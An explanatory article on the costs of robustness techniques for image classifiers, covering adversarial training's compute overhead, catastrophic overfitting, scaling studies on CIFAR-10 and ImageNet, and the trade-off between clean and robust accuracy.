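# What robustness techniques cost in AI training, and why engineers combine few of them

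## What are the main robustness techniques, and what kinds of cost do they carry?

Robustness, in machine learning, is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs differ from its training data in a stated way. A classifier that copes with blurred photographs may still fail on sharp ones from another country, so calling a model "robust" means little without naming the difference. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Much of it follows the discovery in 2014 that small, deliberately computed changes to an input can make a neural network give wrong answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) credits this discovery to Szegedy and colleagues. Four families of technique aim to make models more robust: data augmentation,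 ensembles, adversarial training and worst-case optimisation. They address different failures and carry different kinds of cost.

### Ordinary training

Ordinary training means fitting a model so that its average error on the training data is as small as possible. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Given n training examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label, the procedure looks for the model f with the smallest value of

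R(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where L, the loss, is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, and that is where the trouble starts.

Two models can have the same average error on a test set and perform very differently in use. For example, a hypothetical road-sign classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs, 990 from clear days and 10 from fog. It labels every clear photograph correctly and every foggy one wrongly, so its average error is 1%. On a coastal road where 300 in every 1,000 photographs are foggy, the same classifier would have an error of 30%. A second classifier that labelled every foggy photograph correctly but got ten clear ones wrong would also have a 1% error on the test set, but it would do far better on the coast.

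Engineers still rely on the average because they seldom have anything else. Nearly every evaluation in machine learning assumes that error on a test set approximates error on all future inputs from the same source, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Accuracy on unaltered test inputs, called clean accuracy, measures typical performance fairly well but rare failures poorly, even with a great deal of testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

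### Shift, corruption and attack

Inputs can depart from the training data in at least three ways, and a model's record on one is weak evidence about the others.

Natural distribution shift is a change in the data that nobody engineered. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. Hospitals use different equipment, which stains cell samples differently, so a model trained on data from one set of hospitals may do worse at another. Even a small change can lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues gathered a new test set by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.1% on the original test set to 63.3% on the new one.

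Random corruption is damage such as noise, blur or heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the usual test for it, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet pictures. The score is an average over corruptions:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

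Nobody picks the corruption with a particular model in mind, so bad luck is the worst that can happen.

The line between distribution shift and corruption is not always clear. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classifies weather and lighting as distribution shift, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate snow, fog and brightness and classify them as corruptions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) offers a workable rule, which calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone edited them. Under this rule, real fog in a photograph is a natural shift, while fog added by computer is a corruption. The rule is better for classifying test sets than causes, because noise can come from a cheap camera as well as from editing.

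In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the change because it makes this particular model fail. Measuring resistance to such attacks requires a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they can use. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and Schwinn and colleagues add computational effort. Testers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

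The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the part of the threat model that limits the change to an input. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel. At ε = 4/255, each colour value may change by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They also argue that a model that fails under such a narrow budget will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

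Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attack has altered within the budget. In the ideal definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public leaderboard of robust models, an image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted change:

robust accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε )

Nobody can check every δ for a network of useful size, so testers run attacks and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. A high robust accuracy can therefore mean a strong model or a weak attack. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail, also depends on how strong the attacks are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in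 the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across different threat models or attacker goals.

An ordinary ResNet-50 on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard shows how far apart a model's scores can be. Its accuracy was 76.52% on clean images, 38.12% on corrupted images, and 0.0% under attack at ε = 4/255. The corruption score calls for slight caution, because a copy of the project's release notes on Ecosyste.ms records that the maintainers corrected an unnecessary resizing step in the ImageNet corruption test in May 2022, but this doesn't affect the score under attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to a chosen perturbation.

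### The four families

Data augmentation changes only the training data. The engineer adds altered copies of the training pictures (cropped, recoloured, distorted) under their original labels, then trains as usual on the larger, more varied set. The finished model runs exactly as before. Augmentation mainly targets random corruption, though it may also help somewhat against natural shift. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image networks, follows custom in pairing augmentation with common corruptions and adversarial training with attacks. Success depends on which alterations the engineer chooses. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier experiment in which further training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

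An ensemble changes both training and serving. The engineer trains several models, typically from different random starting points, runs all of them on each query and combines their predictions. This corrects mistakes that the models make on different inputs, but not mistakes they share. Ensembles began as a way to raise average accuracy, so they aren't closely tied to any one of the three troubles. People use them against shift and corruption partly because disagreement among the models is a hint that an input is unfamiliar. They offer no special protection from an informed attacker, who can attack the ensemble as if it were one large model.

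Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and S for the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the most harmful change, and the defender solves the outer minimum by adjusting the model so that even this change does little harm. In practice, each training step first attacks the current model, which takes extra passes through the network, and then trains on the result. This is meant to make the model resist deliberate attacks, but only those within S. A network of a given size takes the same compute to run after this training, but Mądry and colleagues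 found that reliable resistance to strong attacks needed a significantly larger network than accuracy on unaltered inputs did, and a larger network uses more compute on every query.

Worst-case optimisation trains the model to reduce its error on the worst group of examples, or on the worst plausible mix of data, instead of its average error. On the road-sign data, the foggy photographs would dominate training until the model handled them about as well as the rest. The technique suits natural shifts in which the mix of familiar groups changes. In its usual form, someone must define the groups in advance and assign each example to one. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula for adversarial training to Abraham Wald's work on robust optimisation, which is also a source of worst-case optimisation. The two techniques differ in that adversarial training looks for the worst altered version of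 each picture, while worst-case optimisation looks for the worst collection of unaltered pictures.

The RobustBench leaderboard has ResNet-50 entries for two of the families, so they can be roughly compared. AugMix, a form of data augmentation, blends several randomly altered copies of the same picture.

| ResNet-50 with | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 |
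|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.52% | 38.12% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 76.98% | 46.91% | not listed |
| Adversarial training | 64.02% | not listed | 34.96% |

Each technique helps with the problem it targets, but the loss of clean accuracy differs sharply between them. The table has no result for adversarial training on corrupted images. The nearest evidence is a wider adversarially trained network, which scored 34.60% on corrupted images, below the ordinary ResNet-50. The networks differ in size, so this is suggestive at most, but it doesn't support the idea that robustness to attacks automatically brings robustness to corruption.

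### What the techniques cost

Training computation is the arithmetic used to fit the model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A technique's overhead is the extra computation it requires, expressed as a share or multiple of what the model needs without it. Serving computation is the arithmetic used to make each prediction once the model is in use. Lost accuracy is the drop in clean accuracy, such as the 12.5-point difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

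Engineering work is harder to measure, and researchers seldom try. It includes tuning and labelling, such as assigning every example to a group for worst-case optimisation. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods and still found no easy way to predict which would work best, so a team facing a new kind of shift should expect to try several.

Testing may well be the largest expense in defending against attackers. Carlini and colleagues hold that running existing attacks at their default settings is insufficient, because a defence that blocks them can still fail against an attack designed for it. Skilled people therefore have to try hard to break their own work. Croce and colleagues kept whole classes of defence off their leaderboard, including models that make random choices while predicting, because judging them reliably takes slow, custom-made attacks. Schwinn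 and colleagues expect testing language models to take even more human effort. Engineers also have to repeat much of the tuning and testing when the data or the threat changes.

### A classifier that costs one unit

We can compare how much computing the techniques need by applying them all to one imaginary image classifier. Its ordinary training run takes 1 training unit of computing, and each prediction takes 1 serving unit. Suppose the training run goes through 1.28 million pictures 90 times, and processing a picture once in training takes as much computing as three predictions. One training unit then equals about 346 million serving units.

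Technique A raises training to 5 units and leaves each prediction at 1. Technique B is an ensemble of five of the original classifiers, so it needs 5 units for training and 5 for each prediction. The two seem to need equal resources in a laboratory that trains the model, scores it on a few thousand pictures and publishes the results.

The gap between techniques A and B widens as the classifier answers more queries. At 346 million queries, training and serving together take 2 training units for the ordinary model, 6 for technique A and 10 for technique B. At a hundred times as many queries, the totals are 101, 105 and 505. Technique A adds 4 units in both cases, which is twice the ordinary total at the lower volume but about 4% of it at the higher one. Technique B's total is five times the ordinary one at any volume.

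A team that retrains every month incurs the training overhead twelve times a year, so calling it "one-off" is a slight exaggeration. Serving also has limits that spending more in a data centre cannot lift. A car's onboard computer must respond within a fraction of a second on the hardware it has, so a technique that needs five times the computation at serving may be ruled out even if that computation costs little.

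Lost accuracy recurs for as long as a model is in use, like the compute needed to serve the model, though it isn't measured in FLOPs. By the table's figures, adversarial training adds 125 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary photographs, and it helps only when someone attacks the model. If all mistakes matter equally, attacks at this budget would have to make up about 26% of all inputs before the adversarially trained ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one. Few services are attacked that often. But mistakes seldom matter equally, and if an error under attack does a hundred times the harm of an ordinary one, the threshold drops to roughly 0.36%.

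## How much more computation does adversarial training need?

With the usual ten-step attack, each update in adversarial training takes about eight or nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The total computation is often far higher still, because the networks with the best robust accuracy are also larger and train on many more images. Attacks that need less computation can bring the multiple below two, but some can leave a model with no robustness.

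### How the attack works

Most studies of the cost use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applies the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues to CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255.

The inner maximum, the search for the most harmful permitted change, is the expensive part. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers to choose at once, and no formula gives the worst combination. Engineers settle for an approximation, which they find by projected gradient descent (PGD):

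δₜ = proj_S( δₜ₋₁ + α × sign( ∇L(f_θ(x + δₜ₋₁), y) ) )

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and S is again the set of permitted changes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ₀ within the budget.
2. Run the altered picture through the network and compute the loss. This is a forward pass.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. This is the gradient, ∇L.
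4. Move every colour value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
5. Pull any value that has gone past the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually until there have been ten rounds, and then train on the result.

If a colour value is 100, the step is 2 and the budget is 8, the attack can move the value anywhere from 92 to 108. If the value starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The gradient may later turn negative and move the value back down, because the image's other 3,071 values have also changed. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range of 16, so the attack can reach the far side even from a badly placed start.

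Alterations computed for one update can't simply be reused for the next, because each update changes the model's weights and therefore which alterations do the most harm. The standard method computes new alterations for every picture each time it comes up in training.

### Counting the passes

If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, the backward pass takes about 2, one for each of its two calculations. The first calculation finds how the loss depends on the input to each layer, back to the picture, and the second finds how the loss depends on the weights. An ordinary update needs both passes, so it takes about 3 units.

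An attack step needs the forward pass and the input gradient but not the weight gradient, because the weights stay fixed during the attack. Each step therefore takes 2 units of computation, and ten steps take 20. Training on the resulting picture takes the usual 3, for a total of 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary update.

Bartoldson and colleagues put the factor at 9, and the difference comes from their loss function. They use TRADES, which Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write as

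L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards the right answer on the original picture. The second penalises the network when an attack shifts its predictions, measuring the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and weighting it by β. The attack therefore can't start until the network has produced its output on the original picture, which takes 1 unit. The attack itself takes 20. Training then runs forward and backward passes on both versions of the picture, which takes 6 units instead of 3. The total is 1 + 20 + 6 = 27 units, nine times the 3 units of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a program could save one unit by reusing the output on the original picture.

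The same count works for any number of attack steps:

| Attack steps | Units, simple loss | Multiple of ordinary update | Units, TRADES | Multiple of ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 13 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 13 | 4.3 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 27 | 9.0 |

Published multiples vary partly because researchers count computation differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes. If we apply that rule to the attack as well, ten steps take 30 units instead of 20, and the simple multiple rises from 7.7 to 11. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. At the original 2 units per step, 3 times corresponds to a three-step attack and 30 times to an attack of more than 40 steps.

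The multiple per update also leaves out training length and network size, which can affect total computation more than the attack does. Debenedetti and colleagues compared a recipe of 100 passes through the training data with one of 400, which also keeps a running average of the weights and so doubles the memory needed for weights. Their smallest network uses 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass and their largest uses 77.6 billion. Moving from the short recipe on the smallest network to the long recipe on the largest multiplies computation by about 30, even with the same attack.

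That largest run, with ten attack steps and TRADES, took more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 processors. Ordinary training of the same network for the same 400 passes needs a ninth of the computation, so it would take just under two days. A team that has to try several settings would need several months for its experiments instead of a week or two.

### Cheaper attacks and sudden collapse

Two obvious ways to reduce computation are to get more use out of each gradient and to take fewer steps. Free adversarial training does the first. A full backward pass yields both the weight gradient and the input gradient, but ordinary training discards the input gradient. Free adversarial training uses both, updating the weights and the attack at the same time. It shows the network the same batch of pictures several times in a row so that the attack can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes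 through the data. Each update then takes 3 units of computation, the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that every attack relies on a gradient from weights that have since changed.

Fast adversarial training takes one large step from a random starting point. An update takes 5 units of computation instead of 23, or 78% less. In late 2020 RobustBench listed a fast-trained ResNet-18 at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The much larger network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with many steps, had 44.04%. Another shortcut, *You Only Propagate Once*, reached 44.83% on the same kind of network as theirs. The shortcuts could therefore roughly match the results of 2018 with much less computation, but they were well below the best entry of 2020, which reached 65.87% with a larger network and extra data.

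Single-step training has a worse problem than losing a point or two of robustness, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. One large step finds a harmful change only if the loss rises fairly steadily from the original picture to the edge of the budget. During training, the loss can change shape so that the point the attack reaches is harmless, while other points within the budget still fool the network. This can happen suddenly, and the training figures look excellent afterwards because the network resists the only attack used in training.

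*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how abrupt the change can be. Its experiments used a WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the simplest single-step attack and tested with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings. Robust accuracy was 61.58% at a budget of 4/255, but at 8/255 it averaged 0.00% over three runs. Of the four single-step methods compared at 8/255, this was the only one that failed, but it also had the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, so an engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen it.

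Variants of the attack can prevent the collapse. At 8/255, a random start gave 35.77% robust accuracy, stronger noise gave 41.65%, and a version without noise that uses a different measure of the size of a change gave 42.43%. None of these is guaranteed to work. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the stronger-noise method fell to 0.00% at the hardest of four budgets, while ten-step training kept 4.13%. At the three easier budgets, the ten-step method led by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, a small gain for 4.6 times the computation per update. The extra steps are therefore mostly useful for guarding against collapse.

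Engineers can also guard against a collapse, with less computation, by running a strong attack now and then on pictures outside the training set. Debenedetti and colleagues used a 40-step attack on part of the test set to decide when to stop training. A 40-step attack and a final forward pass take 81 units per picture, so testing 500 pictures after every pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would add about 16% to the computation for single-step training. Testing after every fifth pass would add about 3%, but engineers might notice a collapse late.

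On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a usual budget of 4/255, Wang and colleagues trained a network for 200 passes on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then for 20 passes on full-sized pictures with a three-step attack. Shrinking the pictures to a quarter of their area cut computation by 75% and robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three steps in the first stage would have doubled the computation without changing robust accuracy. Using only one step in the second stage lowered it to 50.6%. Even then, training didn't collapse, which fits the CIFAR-10 result at 4/255, though one network on one data set can't show that the smaller budget is always safe.

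### What more computation buys

Even if each update takes nine times as much computation, a developer may still use adversarial training if robustness keeps improving with larger runs. Two CIFAR-10 studies, from 2023 and 2024, tested whether it does, and both had discouraging results.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks, which took more than 10,000 processor-hours. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and they ran the experiments with and without a million artificially generated pictures. They sorted the runs into 19 bands by training FLOPs, took the best robust accuracy in each band and fitted a curve of the form

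robust accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. A thousand times the computation would raise it to 64.3%. Electricity use had an exponent of 0.95, so it grows almost in proportion to the FLOPs while robust accuracy barely improves. The 320 networks were all adversarially trained, so the claim that ordinary training gains more from added computation relies on earlier work by others.

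These numbers are rough. The study has no confidence intervals, and its runs span only a hundredfold range of computation. Its best network reached 60.14% robust accuracy. When the team followed a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%, and careful checking didn't close the gap. By their own curve, ten times more computation would raise robust accuracy by less than half of that gap, so unrecorded details of the training setup may matter more than a lot of extra hardware. The team also found that extra computation helped more when the training data included the generated pictures, so the weak scaling may partly reflect a shortage of data.

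Bartoldson and colleagues pursued the question of data. They made 238 training runs with eight networks of 6 million to 316 million weights, using over 10²² FLOPs in total. Seven picture generators of different quality supplied the training data, and the network saw almost every picture only once. They then fitted the loss with the formula

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

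With good pictures, the best way to use more computation was to increase the number of weights (N) and the number of training pictures (D) at about the same rate. The previous record-holder had 267 million weights and too little data for its size. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation on more pictures, scored 71.59%, about a point higher, and needs less than a third of the computation for each prediction. The largest run used 500 million pictures and over 10²¹ FLOPs, and set a new record of 73.71%.

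The researchers also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about a billion times the computation of their record run, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

The details of an extrapolation over nine powers of ten deserve little trust. The formula correctly predicted results for two generators the team had left out of the fit, but those runs were of ordinary size. A better training method would also change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better methods and network designs. The practical finding, that nobody can reach 90% just by adding computation to the methods of 2024, is more reliable. The two studies support each other on this, though they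 aren't wholly independent, because Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

The explanation for the predicted plateau is that some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says, so a network marked wrong on them may be giving the sensible answer.

The min-max objective assumes that a change within the budget never alters the correct label. This assumption hardly matters for a weak network, because faint noise is enough to fool it. Such noise doesn't fool a robust network, so the attack has to make changes that resemble real visual features. In an image of only 32 × 32 pixels, a shift of 8 in every colour value can blur a horse's legs into the grass or suggest the outline of another animal.

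Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by hand. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the people also rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network, and the rest were too ambiguous to show any clear object.

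Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. People averaged 90.46% on the full test, assuming they would have correctly labelled every picture the network got right. That average is close to the plateau in the scaling formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as a sign that the plateau is a real limit.

The match is suggestive, but the human benchmark is weak because it rests on three researchers judging their own network's errors. The comparison also favours the people, since the attack was designed to fool the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. Whatever the exact figures, if an altered picture of a horse looks like a cat to careful observers, training a network further to call it a horse wastes computation.

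Robust networks can agree with people on some deceptive pictures and still classify others differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the pairs matched individual people's choices about half the time, but this was nearly guaranteed because only one network in a disagreeing pair can match any given answer. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network could therefore reach the human score on CIFAR-10 and still make mistakes that no person would.

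### The best results by 2026 and their cost

Record robust accuracy has improved only slightly since the two scaling studies. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Among them, the best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest entry dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing better models from 2025 and 2026.

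The CIFAR-10 leader has the same design as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same clean accuracy. Its method, MeanSparse, adjusts a network after training, so the extra 1.6 points of robust accuracy probably took little computation beyond the original run. That run used just over 10²¹ FLOPs, which would take about a month on one of the processors in the 3,000-year estimate, running at full speed. A university laboratory could afford that, but the resulting classifier recognizes only ten kinds of tiny picture, and an attacker can still fool it about a quarter of the time.

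On ImageNet, longer training has brought larger gains. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed the record with 38.61%, after only 10 passes through the data with a five-step attack. The 62.12% entry applies MeanSparse to Swin-L, a larger network of a similar kind. Reznik and colleagues describe training a robust Swin-L, very likely the same one, for 300 passes with a three-step attack. By the simple count, that equals 900 ordinary passes, or ten times the imaginary classifier's 90-pass run, which counted as one unit. The 2022 run took about half a unit. The newer network scored 23.5 points higher, but its training took the equivalent of about 20 times as many ordinary passes, and each pass needed more computation because the network is larger.

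The highest ImageNet accuracy under attack, which is not on Bunzel's list, is the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for a network with a billion weights. They measured it with AutoAttack on the same 5,000 pictures that RobustBench uses. According to the notes published with their code, they trained the network on 5.12 billion pictures shrunk to 84 pixels across, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. The attack took two steps in the first stage and three in the later two.

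We can estimate the total computation from this schedule. The network cuts each picture into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 36 patches at the smallest size, and a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight per patch. Counting 7 units for a two-step update and 9 for a three-step one, training took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 90% of it in the first stage. Running that stage at 224 pixels with three steps would have taken about nine times as much computation. The true total is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the text model that Wang and colleagues used to turn captions into labels. The best ImageNet result still seems to have needed only about three times the computation of the CIFAR-10 record, which suggests that careful scheduling and a billion varied pictures can help more than extra computation alone.

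Much of the newer research isn't aimed at beating these records. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, compares add-on defences on small and mid-sized networks. On networks of this size, another method from 2026 scores roughly 50% on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks. Such comparisons are fair between methods and need relatively little computation, but they can't show whether an improvement would hold in a network trained with a hundred times as much. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), by McDonald, Lei and colleagues, including Bartoldson, still describes robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10. It reports that spending more computation when a model answers helps against strong attacks on images mainly when the model has already had some adversarial training.

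## How much ordinary accuracy does adversarial training give up?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same network design. The average drop on ImageNet at 4/255 is similar. Smaller budgets and more training data both reduce the drop, but researchers disagree about whether it could disappear entirely.

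### The measured loss

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how the loss grows with the budget by training the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 in four ways:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

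Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubles the loss in clean accuracy, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then 12.6. The team also tried training on half unaltered and half attacked pictures, which at a budget of 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

Newer robust networks are more accurate, partly because many are larger and trained on more data. Bunzel puts the mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models at 87.1% for those published in 2018 and 91.4% for those from 2024. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design where published figures allowed. The average loss was 7.9 points across 41 CIFAR-10 models (range 2.2 to 15.8) and 8.5 points across 30 ImageNet models, though one of the ImageNet models beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points. The ImageNet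 comparison may understate the loss, because the ordinary networks used their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones.

The loss for the best robust CIFAR-10 model is harder to measure. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%. A smaller ordinary network from the same family scores 95.3%, and the best ordinary network of any design scores 99.5%, so the loss is 1.7 or 5.9 points, depending on the comparison. The lower figure is probably too low, because the robust network very likely trained on millions of generated pictures that the smaller network never had. The higher figure includes the effect of design differences unrelated to attacks. It corresponds to an increase from 5 to 64 errors per 1,000 pictures.

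### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also made the best-known argument that some loss is unavoidable. They invented a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one reliable feature, x₁, and k weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, xₖ₊₁ = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

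If p is 0.95, k is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the reliable feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time, and any single weak feature does so only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier built for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06, or 2η, can move the weak features' mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that averages those features then picks the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

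No classifier can get the best of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − d, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ d × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. The reason lies in the examples where x₁ points to one class and the weak features, taken together, point to the other:

1. In unaltered data, such conflicts make up 5% of examples, and the weak features are right.
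2. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of examples, and x₁ is right.
3. The classifier can't tell an attacked conflict from a natural one, so it has to treat them alike.
4. To keep 99% clean accuracy, it can side with x₁ in at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of conflicts.
5. Under attack, it is therefore right in at most 20% of the conflicts, and 20% of 95% is 19%.

In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, all the features point to the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by predicting the opposite of what all the features indicate, which would ruin its accuracy on unattacked examples.

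Giving up a little clean accuracy sharply raises the limit on robust accuracy. The limit is 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. More training data makes no difference, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of the same conflict in real data. An ordinary linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s relied partly on pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one did not use them. Ordinary training on just the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust. Handwritten digits and linear classifiers are much simpler than photographs and deep networks, though.

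### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes don't overlap as the classes in this task do. They measured the distance from each picture to the nearest picture of another class, defined as the largest difference in any one colour value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair differs by about 54 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the attacker's budget is 8. The distances in three other image collections were also more than twice the budget, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

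They then proved that if pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of up to r. This classifier picks the class of the nearest unaltered picture. An attack can move a picture at most r from its original position, which leaves it at least r from every picture of another class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27, more than three times the usual limit on an attack.

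The measurements can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because a sample from the invented task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, chance alone makes any two examples differ greatly in at least one. In a sample the size of CIFAR-10, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, roughly 70 times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change it. The 19% limit would still apply to new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the pictures that could occur, while they measured only those in the data sets.

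A picture that people would label differently may also be much closer than the nearest photograph of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of pictures attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label.

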